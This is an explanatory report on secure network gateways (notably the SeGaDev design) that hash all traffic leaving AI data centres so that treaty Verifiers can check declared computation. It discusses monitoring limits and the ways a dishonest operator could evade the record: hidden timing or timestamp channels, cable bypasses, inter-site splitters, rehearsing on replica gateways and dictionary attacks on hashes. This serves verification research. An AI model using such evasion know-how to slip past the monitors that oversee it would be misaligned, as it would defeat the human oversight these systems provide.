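# Secure network gateways for verifying data flows out of AI data centres

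## What a gateway is meant to prove, and to whom

In AI verification, a secure gateway is a device or set of devices through which all traffic between an AI data centre and the outside world must pass. It records that traffic in a form that an outside party can check later. It is meant to give that party evidence of what the data centre's chips did, without revealing the AI models, the program code or the customers' data. Researchers proposed such gateways mainly for future agreements between rival states, though a company could use the same equipment to satisfy a regulator. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents the most detailed design, the Secure Gateway Device (SeGaDev), but nobody has yet built one in hardware.

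### Evidence without disclosure

Suppose a government declares that its largest data centres have trained no new AI model since a treaty took effect. Its rival would like to believe this but has good reason to doubt it, since a secret model could be very valuable. The rival can do little to check the claim from outside. Satellites and intelligence services can find buildings and estimate their power supply, but Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that even detailed power readings from inside a data centre do not reliably reveal what kind of work the chips are doing. Testing the AI products that the other country sells misses any uses of AI that it does not offer to the public. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give disinformation farms and cyber attacks as examples in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

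Inspectors with full access would learn more, but few governments or companies would allow it. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) explains that states fear a rival will exploit the weaknesses it finds in their systems, and companies fear losing the insights behind their lead. Human inspectors would also leave with whatever secrets they remembered. One alternative is "confidential computing", a security feature of recent AI chips that lets outsiders confirm which program ran on private data. Harack thinks it is probably good enough for commercial models, but would not rely on it against a serious attack by the United States or China. That doubt is a major reason to use equipment that is separate from the AI chips and simple enough for both sides to examine.

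How detailed the evidence must be depends on the rules being verified. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya imagines a treaty under which developers report every AI system during and after training, run only approved systems, and keep those systems away from banned uses such as fraud. A Verifier who knew only how much computing went into training and how much into serving users could not tell whether anyone had broken these rules, for example by using an approved model to write propaganda. Cankaya therefore wants evidence that identifies each piece of work.

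### Parties, traffic and fingerprints

A gateway has to satisfy two parties, known in computer security as the Prover and the Verifier. The Prover operates the data centre and must show what it did there. It might be a cloud company that has told a treaty body that its chips only answered customers' questions. The Verifier is the outside party that checks the Prover's claims, such as the treaty body's technical staff. A government can play either role, and under a treaty between two states each would probably play both. Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which the Prover is a government in league with all its domestic companies that wants to break the rules in secret, and the Verifier is another such alliance that wants to steal the Prover's models.

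Network engineers classify a data centre's traffic by direction. North-south traffic runs between the data centre and the outside world, such as a user's question and the answer that comes back. East-west traffic runs between machines inside the data centre, such as the intermediate results that thousands of chips exchange while training a model. Egress is data leaving the data centre, including answers to users and copies of finished models sent to other sites.

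The record relies on hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of data that is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse or forge. Changing one comma in a thousand-page contract gives a completely different hash. A hash handed over in advance serves as a commitment, which binds the sender to the data revealed later. For example, a forecaster who publishes the hash of a written prediction in January cannot pass off a different prediction as the original in December.

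A covert channel is any route that carries information the observer does not notice or cannot check. For example, a prisoner could encode a message by choosing which days to post innocent letters home.

### The central inference

The argument for a gateway is that if it records every byte that crosses the boundary, and the Prover can trace those bytes to work it has declared, then the results of undeclared work cannot have left unnoticed.

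The operator of a data centre that claims only to run a chatbot could secretly train a new model there. The finished model is a large file, and to be used elsewhere it has to leave through the gateway, which sends the Verifier a hash of it, as it does for everything else. The Verifier learns nothing from the hash alone, but can later select it and demand the data behind it, for examination in a sealed facility that protects the Prover's secrets. The Prover then has to produce the data that match the hash, and the examiners will find a model that no declared job accounts for. Disguising the file as chatbot answers does not obviously help, because the examiners can run the declared chatbot again on the recorded questions and compare the answers.

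Each step depends on a condition, and the conclusion fails if any of these conditions fails badly. First, the gateway must lie on all or nearly all routes out. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) requires network taps, which copy or intercept traffic on a link, to cover "all or almost all communication". Second, the Prover must be unable to alter the record. Third, traffic that matches declared work must have little room for hidden messages.

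Even when all of them hold, Cankaya and colleagues say that a gateway at the boundary prevents the Prover from getting the product of secret work out, but does not directly prevent the work itself. Blocking the output is nearly as good as preventing the work when the product is a stolen or secretly trained model. It is much less good when a long secret computation produces a useful answer that is a single yes or no.

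### From bandwidth limits to network taps

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes an early, cruder way to control the data entering and leaving an AI cluster. Its purpose was to show that a group of chips was not taking part in a large training run. Chips that train a model together have to exchange gradients, the corrections that each chip calculates for the model's parameters, and these are much larger than text answers to users. The paper therefore suggests limiting how fast data can move in and out. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast links among themselves and an outside link with enough capacity for answers but not for gradients. Inspectors would need physical access to the equipment but no access to the code. The limit restricts what kind of work the chips can do efficiently, but it doesn't record which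 work they did.

In July 2025 Harack and colleagues gave the boundary a name and a stricter job. A "digital perimeter", in their definition, is a physical or digital boundary that data cannot cross without someone noticing. They describe four ways to build one:

- an air gap, with no remote signals in or out, so that couriers carry encrypted files by hand
- network verification, in which special hardware issues commitments for all the traffic that passes
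- a cryptographic boundary, at which everything that leaves is encrypted with keys from both parties, so that neither can read it alone
- network verification and a cryptographic boundary together

Secure gateways are a form of network verification. Harack and colleagues judged it impractical to put such hardware between all the communicating devices in a data centre, because the chips exchange too much data. They preferred to cover the inputs and outputs of larger units, either the whole site or "pods" of chips within it. With gateways at both levels, anyone smuggling data out would have to defeat two devices. They also warned that a Verifier who can inspect all the data at the boundary still may not know its full meaning, since the Prover controls what happens inside and may hide data in what looks like noise. This caution applies to every later design. For very high certainty, they would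 add other mechanisms. Overall, they estimated that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation at the time, but could after about five years of serious effort.

Baker and colleagues, writing in the same month, placed their network taps mostly further in, between racks, servers or individual chips, where a tap can log a random sample of the data that the machines exchange. Taps there give the fullest view of the computation but are the hardest to install, since the strongest versions require manufacturers to redesign hardware right beside the AI chips. Cankaya and colleagues moved the tap back out to the north-south boundary. A tap there gives no direct view of the computation, but they estimate that engineers could fit one to existing clusters of 100,000 chips or more.

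### What a gateway leaves open

Baker and colleagues also supplied the framework that later authors use to specify which part of the problem they are solving. It covers only large-scale computing, which they define as thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Under this framework, organisations confidentially declare which clusters they own and what they use them for. The Verifier then has four subgoals, and a gateway is much more relevant to some than to others.

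| Subgoal | What the Verifier has to establish | What a gateway contributes |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | The declared work happened as the Prover described it | A record to compare with a repeat of the computation |
| 1B | The declared work has the properties that the rules require | Raw material for the tests, but no judgement |
| 2A | Declared data centres did no large undeclared work | Its main purpose |
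| 2B | No large undeclared clusters exist | Nothing |

On 1B, a perfect record can show that a certain model answered certain questions on a certain day, but it does not by itself show whether the model had passed its safety tests or whether the questions were of a forbidden kind. Baker and colleagues consider a Prover who openly declares a forbidden deployment and hopes that nobody notices the missing approval.

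The gap at 2B is more serious, because no gateway can record traffic at a site that the Verifier does not know about. Scher and Thiergart would track the chips rather than rely on finding secret buildings. The supply chain for AI chips is narrow, and advances in distributed training may let many modest sites work together as one large one. Baker and colleagues suggest checking random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, but concede that chips already in circulation are a problem. Harack and colleagues add that data on a country's electricity system can expose omissions in its declarations, although governments consider such data sensitive too.

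These gaps matter because a verification scheme is about as strong as its weakest subgoal. Baker and colleagues reason that a Prover who wants to cheat needs only one way through, and will choose the one where detection is least likely. Against a state with a large hidden cluster, then, even a flawless gateway at the declared sites achieves little. (They note an exception: small violations under several subgoals might add up to a large one.)

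### Cheats who fear exposure

Cryptographers have studied this kind of calculating Prover. Research on secure multiparty computation concerns parties who distrust one another but want to compute a joint result from their private data. Researchers typically assumed either that a dishonest party still follows the agreed procedure or that it may deviate in any way it likes. In 2007, Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries* introduced a more realistic model, the covert adversary, who cheats only with a good chance of getting away with it. Protocols for this setting guarantee a fixed chance of detecting cheating, called the "deterrence factor". *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015) notes that accepting less than certain detection can make these protocols much more efficient than those that must withstand any deviation.

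Cankaya applies the model to treaties. Write *p* for the chance of detection, *C* for the cost that exposure would bring and *G* for the expected gain from cheating. Deterrence works when

*p* × *C* > *G*.

If the Verifier detects one violation in four, exposure has to cost more than four times what the violation would bring.

A covert Prover has to stay hidden on every attempt, while the Verifier needs only one detection. A company protecting a model from theft by a hostile intelligence service is in a similar position to the Prover, because the service can attack its network openly every day, by any method, and keep trying until it succeeds once. If each of a Prover's attempts carries an independent 10 per cent risk of detection, its chance of escaping notice across twenty attempts is only about 12 per cent. Gateway designers can therefore settle for random checks and several layers of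 imperfect defences.

The advantage is real but easy to overstate. A Prover can build a replica of the gateway and practise on it in secret, as Cankaya acknowledges, and would then use only methods that had worked reliably. The risks of being caught on each attempt would no longer be independent, so twenty attempts might be hardly riskier for the Prover than one. The gain may also be so large that no plausible penalty would outweigh it, for example if a single secret model promised a decisive military lead. And the asymmetry does less to protect the Prover's own secrets, since nothing that happens to the Verifier afterwards can undo the leak of a model through the gateway.

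The cost of exposure, *C*, is the least certain of the three terms because it depends on detection persuading someone. A hash mismatch does not show whether the cause was cheating, a bug or a bit flipped by a cosmic ray. If the Prover can always blame a malfunction, *C* shrinks, but if the Verifier treats every fault as a violation, false alarms will soon cause the agreement to collapse. Cankaya proposes testing the system until both sides know its typical errors, and agreeing beforehand on steps of investigation that end in a finding of either error or malice. Cryptographers have faced a similar problem. In the basic covert model, the honest party knows that the other side cheated but cannot prove it to a judge. *Calling Out Cheaters* adds a certificate that anyone can check and nobody can forge to frame an innocent party, and suggests that with such proof even a small chance of detection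 would deter cheating. A gateway's commitments could partly serve this purpose. A Prover who cannot produce any data that fits a commitment will find that hard to explain away, whereas a repeated computation that gives a slightly different result leaves room for argument.

### Diplomacy in late 2026

No agreement yet exists for a gateway to verify. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its Scientific Advisory Board, lists the amount, use and location of computing resources among the things states could verify already or soon. The two leading AI powers have not acted on this. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI, due by November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* also quotes Trump saying that the United States was "not going to be putting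 on brakes". According to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House set no date for the channel to open and left unclear which incidents would justify its use and what each side would share. The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decisions made with AI, while China's state news agency spoke more broadly of keeping AI under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the military pledge will work. The published accounts of the two meetings mention no way for either country to check what the other does in its data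 centres.

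## Where the gateway sits and which traffic it sees

The Secure Gateway Device began as an entry in a technical AI governance challenge held by Apart Research. In *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, Naci Cankaya calls that early version the "border patrol device". Cankaya and the other designers, Jakub Kryś, Jonathan Ng, Luke Marks and Felix Krückel, later developed it into a paper for ICML, a machine-learning conference. They have run the design only as a Python simulation, which handled about 39 megabits per second. Cankaya allows 400 gigabits per second for a site with 100,000 AI chips, roughly ten thousand times as much.

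### Four requirements and an assumption

Networks carry data in packets, small units that each consist of a payload (the content) and headers (addresses and delivery instructions). Cankaya and colleagues want a device that can

- capture everything that enters or leaves the data centre
- protect each side from the other, so that the Prover cannot hide significant amounts of information in the traffic and the Verifier cannot extract the Prover's secrets
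- fit onto existing data centres with 100,000 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, using affordable existing technology where possible
- add as little delay as possible while processing millions of packets a second, the minimum for one typical link at the edge of a data centre

The device has to hold packets briefly to remove any message encoded in their timing, so protection adds some delay. The designers use a window of 10 milliseconds in their calculations. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) gives 10 to 100 milliseconds as the typical time a language model takes to produce one token, which is a word or part of a word. A hold this short makes the answer start slightly later, but the words then arrive at their usual pace, so few chatbot users would notice.

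The design also assumes that most traffic is a language model's answers to outside customers. Providers usually stream these answers, sending each token as soon as the model produces it, and wrap every token in about 200 bytes of labels and formatting. Cankaya and colleagues therefore expect at least roughly as much data to leave the site as to enter it. Such traffic is convenient for the Verifier, because auditors can check answers by running the model again. The assumption fits chatbot sites much better than sites that train models, download large datasets or send finished models elsewhere.

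The gateway limits what the Prover can get out of the data centre but puts no comparable limit on what the Prover can send in. Customers can write whatever they like in a prompt, and the designers do not try to stop anyone from hiding instructions there.

### The path of one request

Suppose a customer asks a chatbot to summarise a contract. The request reaches the data centre's edge router, which connects the site to the operator's wider network. It arrives encrypted, typically with TLS, the standard encryption for internet connections. A front-end machine inside the facility decrypts the request and passes it to the gateway. The gateway overwrites header fields that could carry hidden messages, hashes the payload and forwards the packet. The internal network then delivers it to a compute unit, such as a server or a rack of servers, where the model runs. The answer returns along the same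 path, so the gateway records it before the front-end machine encrypts it.

In this layout the router and the front-end machine are on the outer side of the gateway, though they may be in the same building as the chips, so the Verifier's record begins at the gateway rather than at the building's wall. If the Prover hid a rack of accelerators beside the front-end machine, those chips could communicate with the outside world unrecorded. Cankaya and colleagues would allow the gateway at other points between the edge router and the compute units, provided that the accelerators connect to the outside only through it. Guards, cameras and inspections have to establish this, since the gateway cannot detect a cable that goes around it.

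The point where encryption ends in practice is less certain than the design diagram suggests. The SeGaDev paper describes packets arriving at the facility encrypted, because modern operators encrypt traffic between their own sites. Cankaya, in the study of network taps, writes that operators typically remove TLS earlier, at smaller facilities near their customers, so traffic is often already readable when it reaches the data centre's edge. Practice may differ between operators. Where traffic arrives readable, the gateway can go right at the building's edge, which leaves fewer places to hide equipment on the gateway's outer side.

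### Why the gateway comes after decryption

An auditor who wants to test an answer needs to reproduce the data behind its hash. This is harder if the hash covers TLS-encrypted data, because TLS uses fresh random values for every session, so the same answer looks different each time it is encrypted. Anyone who loses one of those values can no longer recreate the encrypted data, and its hash becomes useless as evidence. A hash of the readable answer avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on those values.

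Putting the gateway after decryption also keeps it simpler, because an ordinary front-end machine can handle TLS. Neither party then has to trust a more complicated gateway. Cankaya does not know whether engineers could implement modern TLS in hardware with mathematically verified logic and no software.

Some data centres encrypt their internal links as well. The gateway then hashes ciphertext, the encrypted form of the data, and cleans only the headers that remain readable. The Prover must keep the session keys alongside its own readable records. If the Verifier later challenges a hash, the auditing environment (the sealed facility for examining challenged data) checks the ciphertext against the hash, decrypts it and examines the content. By then the session has ended, so handing over its key does not expose a live connection.

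A Prover who can choose the keys freely could encode a message in them. A fixed rule for generating keys would remove that freedom but might let an attacker predict them. Cankaya and colleagues suggest a coin-flip protocol, in which two parties who distrust each other produce random numbers that neither can choose.

Confidential computing can hold encryption keys inside the chip, where the operator cannot access them and therefore cannot keep them. Nvidia plans to extend this protection across its processors and the links between them. Cankaya reported in April 2026 that Google's, Amazon's and AMD's AI chips did not encrypt the links between accelerators, so this problem was still an exception. One solution is to leave the tapped links unencrypted. Another is to have the gateway decrypt and re-encrypt the traffic as it passes, which adds complexity and some overhead.

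Cankaya argues that customers would lose little from unencrypted links, because confidential computing is meant to stop a dishonest operator from stealing their data, and a gateway would detect the theft as the data left. However, while a gateway can help reveal that an operator has exported a customer's files, it does not stop the operator's staff from reading them inside the building.

### Passive and active taps

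A passive tap copies traffic without interfering with it. On an optical link it can be a passive splitter, a piece of glass fibre that divides the light without any electronics and sends, for example, 10 per cent of it to a monitor. The original signal continues without delay, though a little weaker. Cankaya expects the loss from a 10 per cent splitter to cause a measurable rise in failures across a large fleet, citing measurements of Meta's data centres in which some links already received much less light than others. Copper cables do not allow passive splitting.

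An active tap receives each packet and sends it out again as a new signal. It can therefore change the packet's timing and rewrite its headers, which a splitter cannot do. However, it adds delay and a new point of failure. The tap must also recognise where packets begin and end, because holding and releasing data at arbitrary points would break up packets and cripple the connection. Engineers have already built reconfigurable chips that read packet headers at more than 400 gigabits per second.

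The north-south boundary is the best place for active taps because its traffic is relatively light and users can tolerate a few milliseconds of delay. Accelerators training a model together exchange far more data, and any delay slows the training, so Cankaya would use passive taps on most links between them. The main worry at the boundary is reliability, because a group of chips loses contact with its customers if its active tap fails. Cankaya estimates that 256 accelerators could earn about $100,000 a day from answering questions, which would easily justify the cost of a spare tap.

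### One perimeter or many

A Verifier could draw a single perimeter around the whole facility or a separate one around each pod of chips. A single perimeter is simpler because only a few optical fibres leave the building. However, the record would show only what left the site, not which of its 100,000 chips produced it.

Cankaya considers pods of a few hundred accelerators large enough for serving customers. A model can run within one pod, so its heaviest internal traffic never crosses the perimeter. The tap captures the questions and answers, the instructions that assign work to the pod, and the files that go in and out. The Verifier can then compare each pod's declared work with that pod's traffic.

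Training does not fit into such small perimeters, because the pods constantly exchange gradients. In Cankaya's example system, a pod of 256 accelerators would produce about 0.77 gigabits per second of streamed answers. Its training links to other pods have a combined capacity of 204.8 terabits per second, more than 250,000 times as much. A perimeter around the entire training cluster keeps that exchange inside. The alternative is to tap the links between pods and record random samples. Cankaya leaves the perimeter's size to negotiation between the Prover and the Verifier.

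Pods also vary greatly in size. Google's can contain more than 9,000 accelerators, and Cankaya notes that an entire training run for a leading model could fit inside one. A gateway around such a pod would record the finished model when it left, but not the traffic between accelerators during training.

### Why a large site needs many devices

Even a single perimeter around a large site would probably need many gateways. Cankaya and colleagues point to Espresso, the system Google uses to exchange traffic with other networks. It spreads packet processing over many ordinary servers, since one central machine would struggle with the volume. They expect to do the same, perhaps with one gateway per pod.

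Part of the reason is memory, because a gateway that rewrites headers must remember its changes for as long as a connection stays open, which takes about 200 bytes per connection. The designers expect around a thousand open connections at a data centre, but their figures could imply far more. At 30 milliseconds per token, a site producing 200 million tokens a second is generating about six million answers at once. The front-end machines could bundle many answers into each connection, but if each answer had its own, the site would have thirty times as many connections as the 200,000 that an earlier header-rewriting device handled.

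Several gateways can form a single perimeter around the whole site if every pod's outside link has its own gateway and the pods exchange data over a separate internal network with no outside link. But some data centres send several kinds of traffic through shared switches. The Verifier then has to check every path that data could take, which is much easier when each kind of traffic has its own cables than when the Verifier has to trust the addresses in packet headers.

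Spreading the work also creates security risks. Cankaya and colleagues suggest doing some of it with software on distributed processors. Cankaya's later plan for a full verification system instead relies on simple taps that run no software, so that an attacker has less to exploit. Each extra device also needs secure installation and a safe power supply, and Cankaya lists both as open problems.

### What the taps would cost

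Cankaya estimates that the hardware for north-south taps would cost less than 0.01 per cent of what the monitored data centre costs. The estimate uses speeds that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek reported for its servers, and compares the hardware's cost with that of Colossus 1, a data centre in Tennessee built by Elon Musk's company xAI.

| Step | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Output of one 256-accelerator pod | 385,000 tokens per second | 26 servers writing answers at about 14,800 tokens per second each |
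| Traffic from that pod | 0.77 gigabits per second | 250 bytes for each token, including its wrapping |
| Traffic from 200,000 accelerators | About 600 gigabits per second | Just under 800 pods |
| Traffic with a safety margin | 60 terabits per second | 100 times the estimate for answers alone |
| Hardware | $885,000 | 150 reconfigurable chips at $5,000 and 300 optical transceivers at $450 |
| Share of the data centre's cost | About 0.01 per cent | $9.3 billion for Colossus 1, as estimated by the research group Epoch AI |

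The SeGaDev paper estimates a similar volume of traffic, about 320 gigabits per second for 100,000 accelerators. This agreement only weakly confirms the estimate, because both calculations start from DeepSeek's figures.

The price covers materials but not engineering or the physical security that stops the Prover from running a cable around the taps. It also excludes the duplicate equipment that the complete SeGaDev would need so that each party can check the other's. These omissions probably do not change the conclusion about hardware. Even at ten times the price, the hardware would be about 0.1 per cent of the site's cost, well below the 1 per cent that Cankaya considers ideal for an entire verification system.

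The mix of traffic crossing the boundary is a more serious uncertainty. Cankaya had no data on this mix at real AI data centres and chose the hundredfold margin to allow for that. Services other than text generation can produce much more data. In tests by Cankaya's team, a fast image generator produced about 300 times as much data per hour of chip time as a language model, though counting the wrapping around streamed text narrows that gap considerably. Operators also send diagnostics, remote commands and large files.

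Even a large underestimate of boundary traffic might add little to the site's cost. If the price of the taps rose in proportion to traffic, the boundary could carry 10,000 times as much data as the answers alone and the taps would still cost only about 1 per cent of the site. The extra traffic is a bigger problem for the value of the evidence, because auditors can recompute a model's answer but not a chip's temperature at a particular moment, so each such reading leaves some room for hidden data. Cankaya roughly guesses that strict rules on these messages could reduce the hidden capacity to around 100 bits per second, and calls testing this guess against real traffic the most important unknown in deciding whether north-south taps are sufficient by themselves. An operator could settle much of this without building anything by publishing a breakdown of its boundary traffic.

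### Frankfurt's taps and Amodo's tests

Stock exchanges already record traffic at high speed for legal purposes. Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, used 60 devices from the network company Arista to copy, timestamp and store the traffic on its trading network. European financial rules require exchanges to keep timestamped records, and some traders have a motive to conceal what they do. Cankaya and colleagues treat this as evidence that existing hardware can produce complete records for use in disputes.

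The Frankfurt exchange's taps are good evidence that taps can keep up with the traffic, but weaker evidence that they would work between rivals. The exchange runs the network and the traders are the suspects, whereas in a data centre the suspect owns the building and has physical access to everything in it. The exchange's devices also only need to copy traffic, while a secure gateway has to rewrite it. Cankaya says nobody has yet built a header-rewriting device directly into the circuits of a reconfigurable chip, which is the form a treaty would probably require.

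Amodo Design, a hardware company, is prototyping the combination of network taps and repeated computation, according to *Fides*, an open-source software testbed for taps that hash packets. Amodo has also published a technical assessment that, according to Cankaya, compares types of tap and focuses on lost light, reliability and delay. The company is now investigating whether passive splitters work at the speeds of modern optical links under realistic conditions. If they do not, taps inside the data centre will be slower and more expensive to deploy, and verification will depend more on gateways at the boundary.

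### Training across several sites

A reader of Cankaya's system overview asked whether the scheme would have to forbid training one model across several data centres, since the sites would exchange enormous amounts of data and some of it might go to unmonitored computers. The reader suggested placing gateways at every authorised site and requiring the hashes of data leaving one site to match the hashes of data arriving at another.

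Matching hashes would show that the data arrived unchanged, but a splitter on the cable between the sites could copy the data without changing any hash. A cable that runs for hundreds of kilometres is much harder to secure than a building, and Cankaya accepts in a reply that these links would be difficult to protect.

Cankaya would instead treat each cluster separately and require the Prover to explain everything that enters or leaves it, whatever its destination. Any data copied along the cable would then be data that the Prover already has to account for. Recording all the training traffic would be expensive, so passive taps would cover every link and a selector would read a few links at random, without the Prover knowing which or when.

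Random sampling is weaker than a complete record. For taps between pods, Cankaya considers sampling 0.01 per cent of the traffic. Evenly spread samples would catch about 100 megabytes of a stolen one-terabyte model, but would almost always miss a message of a few kilobytes. Passive taps also cannot remove hidden signals. The island approach could therefore make it risky to move a whole model secretly between sites, while protecting much less against small leaks.

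Cankaya does not see this as an immediate obstacle, because future data centres will probably be large enough to train leading models at a single site. That may be true for a company free to build wherever it likes, but a Prover under a treaty could choose to spread its training across sites because the links between them are harder to monitor. Scher and Thiergart expected advances in distributed training to make this easier. Cankaya's proposal partly avoids the problem by starting with sites that serve customers and auditing finished models until methods for verifying training are ready.

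## Recording the traffic as hashes

Whether a site has one gateway or hundreds, the resources needed to keep the record and how well it protects the Prover's secrets depend mainly on which bytes go into each hash and how many.

### Payloads without headers

The SeGaDev hashes payloads but not headers. Networking software writes new headers for every packet, often including random numbers, and operators do not normally keep these headers. If the hashes covered headers, the Prover would have to store every header to reproduce the hashes, which Cankaya estimates would roughly triple the storage required. Leaving headers out also simplifies the device, because the gateway can compute the same hash before or after it rewrites the headers.

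The payload includes the 200 bytes or so of labels around each token, and the Prover must be able to reproduce all of them.

An operating system may divide the same answer among packets differently each time it sends it, so a hash over a fixed number of packets could cover different bytes. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* calls a reproducible definition of the payload the most important open question. The simplest solution is for the Prover to store the data exactly as it left. Equipment for this already exists. Cankaya notes that until May 2026, US federal agencies at the highest level of logging had to keep complete packet recordings for 72 hours. Alternatively, the Prover could use networking software that always divides data in the same way. Cankaya says that researchers have shown this working across several machines but have not yet published the results.

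### What each side keeps

The Verifier receives only hashes, over a dedicated optical fibre. The Prover receives a copy of the same signal so it can check that the device sends nothing else.

The record must also include times, because the Verifier may want to know what a group of chips was doing on a particular night. In Cankaya's study of network taps, the tap adds a timestamp to each hash. The later designs drop the timestamp because a device could use it to send the Verifier a secret message. If the device reports the time to the nearest billionth of a second, the message could be hidden in the last few digits, and the Prover could not tell it from ordinary clock error. In these designs, both parties instead note when each hash reaches them. The signal reaches both at almost the same moment, so their records should agree. The recorded times are slightly late because the device holds data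 briefly, but a few milliseconds hardly matter for identifying which job was running.

This arrangement works best if the Verifier's receiver is close to the gateway, because on a longer link the Prover might be able to intercept the hashes and drop the incriminating ones. Cankaya suggests putting the receiver in or near the Prover's building, but has not settled on a location. The taps could also guard against dropped hashes by regularly signing a summary of all the hashes so far, which would not match the hashes received if any were missing.

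The Prover stores the payloads for as long as the agreement requires. The hashes would reveal any change to the payloads, but the Prover could still delete them, so Cankaya treats missing data as a failed challenge.

### The hashing boundary

The hashing boundary is the amount of traffic covered by one hash. Cankaya and colleagues give an example with a boundary of 150 frames. A frame is the unit in which Ethernet, the usual standard for data-centre networks, carries a packet. In the example, a model answers one customer's prompt with 120 tokens and another's with 70, each token in its own frame. The first hash covers the whole first answer and the beginning of the second.

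| Hash | Answer | Tokens covered | Frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | First | 1 to 120 | 120 |
| First | Second | 1 to 30 | 30 |
| Second | Second | 31 to 70 | 40 |
| Second | Later answers | Whatever comes next | 110 |

The Prover can compile this list as the traffic leaves, because it knows the boundary and how many frames each answer took up. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), an earlier version of the same paper, presents the list as a lookup table. If the Verifier challenges the first hash, the Prover looks it up and finds that it must send both prompts, both answers and the token positions to the auditing environment, which rebuilds the 150 frames and hashes them again.

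In real traffic, answers overlap instead of following one another as in the example. A pod of 256 accelerators producing 385,000 tokens a second would be working on more than 11,000 answers at once, so almost every one of 150 consecutive frames would belong to a different answer. The Prover would have to record the order in which the tokens left, and the auditors would have to rebuild parts of about 150 conversations to check a single hash. The gateway could avoid this by keeping a separate hash for each answer, but this would require more memory and more complicated logic.

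The size of the boundary also determines how much the two sides have to store and recompute. Hashing every frame produces the most hashes but leaves the least to recompute after a challenge. One hash for a whole month would take almost no space, but checking it would mean repeating a month's work. With a large boundary, one lost byte also invalidates the hash for the entire group. Cankaya lists the best size as an open question, which the two parties would have to settle in advance.

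A reader of Amodo Design's post proposed avoiding most of this trade-off by arranging the hashes in trees or chains. In a hash tree, the gateway hashes each packet, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains. The Verifier stores only that last hash but can still challenge small pieces of traffic. To show later that a particular packet was among a million others, the Prover only has to produce the packet and about 20 intermediate hashes.

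### The manifest

A lookup table like the one above is a simple manifest, the Prover's own list of which hashes belong to which pieces of work. Cankaya's system overview describes two versions. The private manifest goes only to the auditing environment and can include the tokens themselves and compressed samples of the model's intermediate calculations. The optional public manifest gives the Verifier broad labels, for example that one range of numbered hashes is the answer to a prompt and the next is a file download.

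The Verifier does not have to trust these labels, because the auditing environment can compare them with the data. But the labels can influence which hashes the Verifier challenges. If it mostly challenged file downloads, a Prover smuggling out a model would label it as chatbot answers. The Verifier therefore has to pick some hashes at random, regardless of their labels.

The Verifier needs a manifest because the simplest kind of tap records traffic without identifying its contents. Cankaya favours such a tap, with fixed circuits that read the delivery headers and never interpret the payload. It cuts the stream of bytes at arbitrary points, so without a manifest the Verifier has to challenge long runs of hashes to be sure of including complete files.

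A tap that recognised files could give each one its own hash, which would make challenges more precise. However, it would need complicated logic to interpret data that a hostile Prover has chosen, and attackers often find exploitable errors in such logic. Cankaya asks readers whether the extra precision would be worth the risk. It probably would not be, since a manifest that auditors can check provides much of the same precision without complicating the device.

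### A year of storage

Cankaya and colleagues estimate the most storage that a site with 100,000 of Nvidia's Hopper accelerators would need. They assume that each accelerator produces 2,000 tokens a second and that each token travels as a 200-byte message in its own frame. The gateway hashes each frame separately with SHA-256, a standard function that produces 32-byte hashes.

- **Tokens:** 100,000 × 2,000 = 2 × 10^8 a second, or 6.3 × 10^15 a year
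- **Hashes:** 6.3 × 10^15 × 32 bytes = 2.0 × 10^17 bytes, or about 200 petabytes (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes)
- **Readable data:** 6.3 × 10^15 × 200 bytes = 1.26 × 10^18 bytes, or about 1,260 petabytes

A 28-terabyte disk costs about €500, so the Prover would need 45,000 disks, costing about €22.5 million. The Verifier would need about €3.6 million worth of disks for its hashes. The designers estimate that storing the readable data would cost less than 1 per cent of the price of such a data centre. At Colossus 1's price per accelerator, it would be roughly half a per cent.

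Most of the assumptions inflate these figures. Few sites run at full capacity all year. Providers can send several tokens in one message, and a standard frame has room for seven of these messages. If each hash covered 150 frames, the Verifier's 200 petabytes would shrink to 1.3. The Prover could also store only the tokens and rebuild the repetitive labels from a template. At four bytes per token, the answers would take up about 25 petabytes instead of 1,260.

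Other omissions make the cost estimate too low. The €22.5 million covers only bare disks for a single copy of one year's data. It excludes servers, electricity and the backups a Prover would want if a broken disk could mean a failed challenge. The calculation also leaves out prompts. The designers argue that even if prompts contained 20 times as many tokens as answers, they would need only about a tenth of the space, but this allows just one byte per token. Cankaya elsewhere assumes four characters per token for English, which would make prompts add about 40 per cent to the total. Storage would still be affordable for a chatbot site, but a site that handles many images or videos could need much more.

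All the answers leaving this site would fill a one-terabyte drive about every 25 seconds. Baker and colleagues estimate that a single tap inside a data centre could fill such a drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds, and they would record only random samples there.

### Guessing what a hash contains

Nobody can feasibly reverse a hash, but someone who suspects that a message says "yes" can hash "yes" and compare the results. In a dictionary attack, the Verifier hashes a long list of likely messages in advance and looks up each hash that arrives. Language models typically choose from about 200,000 tokens. If each hash covered one token plus predictable labels, the Verifier would need only that many entries to read every answer.

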